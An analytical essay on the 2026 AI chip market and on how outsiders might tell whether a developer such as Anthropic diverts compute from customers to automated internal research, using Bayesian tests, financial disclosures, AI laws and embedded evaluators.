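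Market-wide contract prices for two of the best Blackwell models fell by 10% in November. It was the first monthly fall on record for most types of contract, according to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). SemiAnalysis attributed the fall to new supply rather than weak demand. For most of 2026, the big AI companies had tied up almost all new chips in contracts of up to five years, leaving very few for buyers who wanted shorter ones. Now a programme run by Nvidia was adding more than 600 megawatts of capacity, mostly on contracts of one to three years. New US export rules had also left about 300 megawatts without its foreign tenants. A buyer could already reserve 20,000 chips for use from February 2027, a short wait for an order of that size.

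Some buyers even have too many chips. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus, and The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* quotes brokers who said some AI startups were quietly trying to rent out servers. Anthropic has decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200 chips from SpaceX, according to 钛媒体. A company very short of chips, whether for customers or research, would probably have kept them, but Anthropic may have newer and cheaper ones arriving.

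Musk disagreed that the market as a whole had eased. He said rents were falling for clusters of fewer than about 5,000 chips without fast connections, but still rising steeply for large, well-connected ones. Musk is not neutral, since SpaceX rents out chips as well as looking for them. But the distinction is plausible, and it matters because large training runs need well-connected clusters and serving customers mostly doesn't. If chips suitable for serving customers became cheap while chips suitable for training stayed scarce, a developer could rent the cheap ones for customers and keep the best for research, as SpaceX is trying to do.

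Demand, at least in dollars, has also become easier to plan for. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter according to its amended prospectus, or by 45% in the earlier figure that Mowshowitz cites. Either rate is roughly 4.5-fold growth in a year, which is well within the range Anthropic had planned for and not far above the fourfold annual growth in computing power at the leading companies. Mowshowitz expects that growth picked up again in the fourth quarter, and blames the slow third quarter partly on weaker models and stronger competition.

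Token counts suggest much faster growth in use. Traffic on OpenAI's API rose between October 2025 and March 2026 at a rate equivalent to roughly sevenfold growth in a year. In March, Alderson found Alibaba's leading model producing only 6 tokens a second on the marketplace OpenRouter, which looked like a severe shortage of serving capacity. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that by November use was still surging while spending had slowed sharply. The heaviest business users were slowing their spending the most, partly because cheap models could now do much of their work. A cheap model usually takes less compute per token, so the need for chips has probably grown more slowly than the number of tokens.

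The shortage seems to have eased since the spring but not ended. Anthropic's customers had looser limits by the autumn, small buyers could find chips again, and rental prices had begun to fall from a very high level. Analysts at Bank of America forecast in the spring that demand would exceed supply until at least 2029, and one month of lower prices is too little to prove them wrong.

### Who goes without

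A surge in demand explains why chips are scarce, but not why customers are the ones who go without them. A developer with more than half its compute in research decides whether research or customers bear the shortage. That decision is the best reason not to treat a demand surge as a complete explanation.

But outsiders see only the customers' part of a shortage. Suppose a developer has 100 chips and gives 60 to research and 40 to customers. Customers now want 60 and researchers want 90. If the split stays the same, each group gets two-thirds of what it wants. The researchers wait in an internal queue that outsiders don't hear about, while the customers complain in public, so customers seem to bear the whole shortage even though the developer is treating both groups equally.

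AI companies have sometimes limited their own research to serve customers when computing power was short. OpenAI borrowed compute from its researchers to make images for customers in March 2025, and a source told Axios that Anthropic schedules its training around peak hours. These are only two cases, and the one about Anthropic comes from an unnamed source.

Protecting research during a surge also doesn't mean that anything has changed. The critic's point would support the signal only if customers bore more of a shortage than they did in an earlier one of similar size. OpenAI's 2025 loan of research compute could serve as the earlier case if the company refused to make a similar loan in a similar surge after automating more of its research.

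A surge in demand doesn't rule out a diversion of computing power to research, though, and the two may become more likely to occur together. The coding agents that brought Anthropic so many customers in early 2026 also do much of its own engineering. A better agent both attracts more customers and makes research chips more valuable. The developer would then have a stronger reason to keep chips from customers just when it could truthfully blame the shortage on demand.

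## How to tell diversion from ordinary demand

Tighter limits and slower answers are very weak evidence of diversion because they often occur even when no developer has moved chips to research. A few other observations would be much better evidence, but the best of them depend on figures that developers keep private. The observations available for Anthropic in the first half of 2026 mostly point to ordinary demand.

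### How far a symptom should shift a belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. It is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that a diversion has happened divided by the probability that it hasn't:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if there is a diversion, divided by the probability of seeing it if there isn't. Evidence with a ratio of 1 doesn't make a diversion any more or less likely.

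The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a developer has recently diverted compute to research. Customers would notice a symptom 80% of the time if it had, and 50% of the time if it hadn't, because demand surges and faults are common. In 1,000 such cases, 50 would be diversions, and customers would notice a symptom in 40 of those and in 475 of the other 950. A symptom therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.6 and raises the probability of a diversion from 5% to only about 8%.

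Now add one observation that is ten times likelier with a diversion than without. The probability jumps to about 46%. The starting point matters a great deal too:

| Probability at the start | After a symptom | After a symptom and one tenfold observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 14% |
| 5% | 8% | 46% |
| 20% | 29% | 80% |

Nobody knows how likely diversion is before looking at the evidence in a particular case. The lack of documented diversions is a reason to start with a low probability, but nearly all the known episodes of shrinking service date from before AI did much of the research.

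Additional symptoms don't help much in identifying diversion. It would take seven independent symptoms to raise the probability of diversion from 5% to above 50%, and symptoms are rarely independent. If answers slow down, limits tighten and the service goes down in the same week, one shortage probably caused all three.

### Total tokens served

The most useful extra number for an outsider is probably the total tokens that a developer serves to customers. Limits tighten in both a demand surge and a large, sudden diversion, but the total reaches a record high in the surge and falls in the diversion. A fall while customers keep hitting their limits could well be ten times more likely with a diversion than without one, because a company with unmet demand has few other reasons to serve less. It might have lost chips, or moved customers to a bigger model that takes more compute per token.

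A rise in the total tokens served to customers is much weaker evidence against diversion than a fall is evidence for it. A developer whose compute is growing fast can give research a larger share and still serve more tokens each month.

OpenAI has occasionally published token totals for its API. Anthropic's prospectus contains no such totals and doesn't give revenue or cost per token, as Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) point out in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*. They want a common definition of a token so that investors can compare companies. This test needs one too, because if a new model splits the same text into 20% more tokens, the count rises by 20% although customers get no more work done. Coding agents also reread huge amounts of stored text using little computing power, so a count of tokens written would be more useful than a count of all tokens.

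### Limits outside peak hours

Research can run all night, when most customers are asleep. A large enough diversion of computing power would leave too little for customers even at night, while an ordinary surge in demand might not.

A diversion would have to be large to cause a shortage at night. In the earlier example of peak and night-time demand, research would have to take more than half of customers' chips before customers ran short at night. Customer demand could also cause a night-time shortage if it more than doubled, and Anthropic's demand roughly tripled in the first quarter of 2026.

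Data for this test are easy to get, since developers publish most of their limits and anyone can time a response at 3 a.m. But a developer might also tighten limits at all hours to save money. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, written before the prospectus came out, argued that investors would not tolerate partly subsidised use for long. Under this test, a company that cuts off heavy subscribers because it loses money on them looks the same as one that cuts them off to free chips for research.

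The test gives better evidence against diversion than for it, since an offer of extra use at quiet hours suggests that no automated researchers need those chips then.

### Service after new chips arrive

If demand caused a shortage, new chips should relieve it, at least until demand catches up again. A developer that wanted more compute for research could use the new chips for that and leave customers' limits unchanged.

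If a developer loosens its limits on customers soon after a delivery of chips, that is therefore some evidence against a diversion. It is harder to interpret limits that stay in place, because the delivery may have been too small to meet demand. Suppose customers need 150 chips and have 100. If the developer gives them all 30 chips from a new delivery, they are still 20 short, so it may keep its limits even though research got none of the new chips.

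Outsiders can date changes in usage limits to the day, but they can't date deliveries of computing capacity nearly as well. Forlini reports that Anthropic made a series of deals with SpaceX from May to October 2026 for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. Announcements of such deals don't show when the chips start running. Strauss and O'Reilly add that the prospectus doesn't state how much of Anthropic's contracted capacity has arrived or is in use. If it did, outsiders could check whether limits stayed tight month after month as capacity grew, which would be one of the better tests for diversion.

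### One developer against its rivals

A worldwide chip shortage or a popular new kind of agent should affect all the big developers at about the same time, while a diversion at one company should affect only that company's customers. To tell them apart, an outsider can subtract the average change in service at rivals from the change at the company. If response times rise by 50% at one developer and by an average of 40% at its rivals, only the extra 10 percentage points need a separate explanation.

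Supply can explain some differences in service between companies, so any comparison should account for how fast each is adding compute. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that OpenAI's spending has grown more slowly than Anthropic's, about threefold a year. If Anthropic's service gets worse than OpenAI's while its compute grows faster, a general chip shortage is a poor explanation. That leaves faster growth in demand or a larger shift of compute to research.

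Rivals make a poor control group because they compete for the same customers. When people leave ChatGPT for Claude, demand falls at one company and rises at the other, so subtracting the rival's change from the developer's exaggerates the difference. A rival may also loosen its limits on purpose when it sees a competitor in trouble. And if several developers automated their research at about the same time, they might all divert compute at once, and the subtraction would hide the diversion.

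### Revenue against total compute

A developer that moves compute away from customers should see its revenue grow more slowly than its compute. In a demand surge, revenue should grow faster. Let R be the research share, measured in dollars, and v the revenue that each dollar of compute for customers brings in. Then

revenue / total compute spending = (1 − R) × v

If v stays the same, a diversion raises R and lowers the left side. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose by 144% and its compute costs by 64%, according to Strauss and O'Reilly. The left side therefore rose by about half in three months, which points to ordinary demand rather than a diversion.

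But v can change quickly. In 2025, each dollar Anthropic spent on compute for customers brought in an estimated $1.70. In the first half of 2026, it brought in at least $5.40. If v can triple that fast, customers' share of compute could fall from 40% to 13% and revenue would still keep pace with total compute. The test can therefore detect a diversion only when prices, models and the mix of customers stay the same.

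The test can also give a false alarm. It might have done so in the third quarter, when expensive short-term chips helped make compute costs grow faster than revenue. Accounting changes will soon make the test less reliable. Anthropic used to buy computing mainly as a service and book the cost as capacity became available. It is now leasing equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip designer Broadcom, and Strauss and O'Reilly explain that these leases are accounted for more like investments in equipment. The reported cost of compute could therefore change a good deal even if no chips move between customers and research.

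### Service on partner clouds

Customers can also buy Claude from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through their marketplaces. Because Anthropic can't move chips that a partner controls, a diversion should slow Anthropic's own API but not the partner's service, whereas a general surge in demand should slow both.

This is the cheapest of the six experiments. Someone with an account on each service could send the same prompts to the same model every hour and compare the delays. A sudden gap would be interesting, but ordinary demand could explain it. Claude Code subscribers connect to Anthropic directly, so a surge in their use might slow the direct service but not the partners' services. Businesses that can use either route will switch to the faster one, which spreads the delay and closes the gap. Partners can also have their own shortages, especially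 if they put their own products first.

It is also unclear which chips each partner controls. Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it earns through each of the three or how much it pays each one, and Strauss and O'Reilly note that it had not yet filed its contracts to buy computing power from them. They think securities rules already require Anthropic to disclose contracts its business substantially depends on. Disclosing them could make this test much more useful.

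### Anthropic in the first half of 2026

Anthropic's customers saw symptoms in the spring, so the example starts with a probability of diversion of about 8% before any of the tests. The likelihood ratios below are rough judgements to show how the evidence combines. A ratio below 1 is evidence against a diversion.

| Test | What happened | Illustrative ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Total tokens served | Anthropic published no totals | 1 |
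| Limits outside peak hours | Double session allowance off-peak in March, weekly allowance unchanged | 1/2 |
| Service after new chips arrive | Limits rose on the day of the first SpaceX deal | 1/2 |
| Rivals in the same weeks | OpenAI loosened limits, GitHub tightened them | 1 |
| Revenue against total compute | Revenue grew much faster in the second quarter | 2/3 |
| Service on partner clouds | No known measurements | 1 |

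Together these reduce the probability from 8% to between 1% and 2%. The May relief counts for more because demand had not fallen. InterCapital puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $30 billion early in the second quarter and $47 billion by late May. Anthropic raised its limits while revenue grew by more than half in about two months, so customers very probably got more computing power.

Comparing Anthropic with its rivals does not help distinguish diversion from ordinary demand in this case. OpenAI loosened its limits while Anthropic tightened its own, which is consistent with diversion at Anthropic. But customers were also moving from ChatGPT to Claude, which could also explain the difference, and GitHub ran into similar trouble a few weeks later.

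Anthropic had an early version of Mythos Preview running internally from February 24, a month before the peak-hour rule, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). This timing is barely evidence of diversion without a figure for how much compute the internal use took. A very large model takes a lot of compute to run, but developers routinely use new models internally before releasing them, including in months when service to customers is good.

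The accounts, by contrast, are evidence for a diversion, because they suggest that customers' share of Anthropic's compute spending fell between 2025 and the first half of 2026. The 2025 figure is shaky, so this finding may be only three times as likely with a diversion as without one. In that case, the probability of a diversion rises back to 4%, close to where it started. If the finding is ten times as likely with a diversion, the probability rises to 12%.

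The six tests give good evidence of a demand surge but much weaker evidence that no diversion accompanied it. One uncertain number from the accounts offset most of the evidence they provided. An exact figure for the share of computing power used for research, before and after March, would have been more informative than all six tests together.

### When automation grows and service stays good

The signal can also be missing when a developer has automated much of its research, because the developer may find new chips or let research use idle ones instead of diverting compute. Suppose such a developer diverts compute only 30% of the time. With the same illustrative chances of a symptom as before, its customers would see one 59% of the time (0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 50%), compared with 50% for customers of a developer that had automated little.

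Someone who thought heavy automation was 50% likely should therefore move to 54% after seeing a symptom, or to 45% after seeing good service. Both are weak evidence, but reading too much into good service would be the more dangerous mistake because people might stop looking.

Anthropic raised its limits and lowered its prices in the late summer and autumn of 2026, when METR found that AI was speeding up the company's development. This may be a real case.

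Automating AI research could even make the signal weaker. Delaney and colleagues expect that companies may become reluctant to release models that greatly speed up AI research, since a release would help their competitors. Customers would then keep their existing service and have no new limits or delays to complain about. A company can use a model internally long before the public can, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 for about six months.

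### Measuring the split directly

Someone with access to a developer's records would not need to rely on these inferences. The most useful records would show how compute is distributed across uses, which is Metric 12 proposed by Chan and colleagues, and how much compute goes to experiments that AI designed and coded, compared with experiments that people did. Delaney and colleagues suggest reporting the second measure in their guide to the reports that companies write about the risks of internal AI use.

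The two measures answer different questions. In this invented example, a developer has 100 chips throughout:

| Case | Research chips | Customer chips | Research compute on AI-designed experiments | What customers see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 40 | 10% | Normal service |
| Automation without diversion | 60 | 40 | 60% | Normal service |
| Diversion for a training run designed by people | 80 | 20 | 7.5% | Worse service |
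| Diversion for automated research | 80 | 20 | 45% | Worse service |
| Demand surge | 60 | 40 | 10% | Worse service |

Customers have the same experience in the last three cases, and they can't tell the second from the starting point. An inspector who had both measures and also knew demand could tell all five apart.

Delaney and colleagues also suggest comparing what a company spends on inference for its research models with what it pays its human researchers. If it spends $600 million on inference and $300 million on researchers, the ratio is 2. A surge in customer demand doesn't directly change this ratio, but a rise in the price of compute does. If chips cost twice as much, the ratio becomes 4 with no more agents at work. Chan and colleagues propose measuring the capital share, which is compute as a percentage of all research spending. This measure has the same weakness, and it also rises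 when a company trains a bigger model.

Outside estimates are too imprecise to replace these records. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s, with a 90% interval from 842,000 to 1.717 million. If customers had 40% of it, they had between 337,000 and 687,000. With a range that wide, a diversion of a tenth of the company's compute, about 119,000 H100 equivalents, would be too small to detect.

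### What the law reaches

Laws in California, New York and the European Union deal with the risks of internal AI use, but none of the requirements Delaney and colleagues describe makes a developer report how it divides compute between research and customers.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have nearly identical rules requiring large developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Developers must also report on those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Neither law sets a minimum standard for the framework, and developers have wide discretion over what they report. SB 53 uses a compute threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which models count, so regulators already expect developers to track some of their compute. California's law is in force, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

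The EU's AI Act is less clear about internal use. The accompanying Code of Practice goes further, but only for companies that sign it. They must assess the capability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and tell the European AI Office how they have used a model, including to develop other models. A company could meet the reporting duty with a paragraph of description and no numbers. Chan and colleagues note that the Act requires some disclosure of the compute used for pre-training, the first stage of training. That leaves out the compute used for experiments, research agents and customers.

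The American laws do require a developer to follow the framework it publishes, so a company that promised there to report its compute split would have to do so. But no company has an obvious reason to make that promise. A regulator might get further with a rule from the guide by Delaney and colleagues that a company should explain why it leaves out a kind of evidence. They offer the guide as good practice beyond the legal minimum, so this too is only a recommendation.

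### What investors could ask for

Outsiders have so far learned more about compute from disclosures required by securities law than from those required by AI law. They know from Anthropic's prospectus, for example, that research accounted for most of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. But such filings are designed to protect investors, and they report spending over months. If a developer moved 10% of its compute to research for three weeks of a 13-week quarter, research's average share for the quarter would rise by 2.3 percentage points, which outsiders could easily mistake for the effect of a change in chip prices.

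Strauss and O'Reilly want the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to ask for more disclosure. They point to oil and gas companies, which must report their production volume, average sale price and average production cost under common definitions. The equivalent for AI would be tokens served, revenue per token and cost per token.

Those figures would help to find diversions, although Strauss and O'Reilly want them for other reasons. Suppose a company served 1,000 trillion tokens in a quarter at a compute cost of $1.50 per million, or $1.5 billion in total. If its whole compute bill was $5 billion, the other $3.5 billion, or 70%, paid for research or idle capacity. An outsider could repeat the calculation every quarter and see how tokens, costs and the remainder each changed. The SEC can request additional information before a listing, so it could act without a new law, at least for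 Anthropic, but it couldn't do the same for companies that never list.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access much like that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

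People with this kind of access can detect a diversion more easily than anyone outside, since they could compare the developer's records from before and after a cut in service. But each of OpenAI's assessors works within a scope agreed with the company, so OpenAI can leave compute out. Neither company is known to have asked its evaluators to report regularly on how compute is split between research and customers.

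METR's study of Anthropic came closest, but the compute check that was dropped from it concerned safety work, so even a complete answer would not have shown whether customers had lost anything.

These arrangements also depend on the companies' goodwill. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a commitment to keep embedded evaluators whatever its rivals do, which makes the evaluators the most promising place to add a compute check soon. But a check that a company can withdraw is least dependable when the company has something to hide, which is when the check matters most.

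### Secrecy and inconsistent categories

Companies can reasonably object that their compute figures are valuable to competitors. Chan and colleagues note that competitors could also use the figures to learn how productive a company's research is. Many developers stopped disclosing even their pre-training compute in 2024.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the figures in confidence, perhaps publishing only totals for the industry. Publishing only totals would protect companies but tell the public less. If five developers of equal size each used 10% of their compute for internal inference and one of them went to 40%, the published average would rise to 16%. The public would see the rise but not which company caused it. A regulator with the individual figures could identify the company and ask it for an explanation.

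An AI company could also publish the share of its compute that goes to research and withhold the total. A rival that learned Anthropic's research share was 60% would still have to estimate the total to work out the amount, and that estimate could be wrong by hundreds of thousands of chips. The share would still reveal something about strategy, particularly if it jumped a few months before a release, but delaying publication would reduce that problem. The secrecy objection is therefore a good argument against publishing everything immediately but a weak one against confidential reports.

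The second objection is that companies classify their computing work differently. An engineer might use the same agent to fix a product and to write a training experiment. Reinforcement learning consists largely of running a model, so one company might count it as training and another as inference. A company could also make automation appear to fall by relabeling some of its internal inference.

Chan and colleagues suggest that companies hire outside organisations to collect the data by a standard method, and that third parties corroborate the results. They point out that standard tax definitions already make research spending easier to compare. Comparing a company with its own past avoids many of the differences between companies, provided the company recalculates its old figures whenever it changes its categories. Embedded evaluators could check a random sample of jobs to see whether the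 labels are honest.

Most of the work that is hard to classify is within research, which makes automation difficult to measure. But detecting diversion only requires separating work for customers from everything else. Developers already have to do this, since they bill most customers by the token and enforce usage limits on the other customers.
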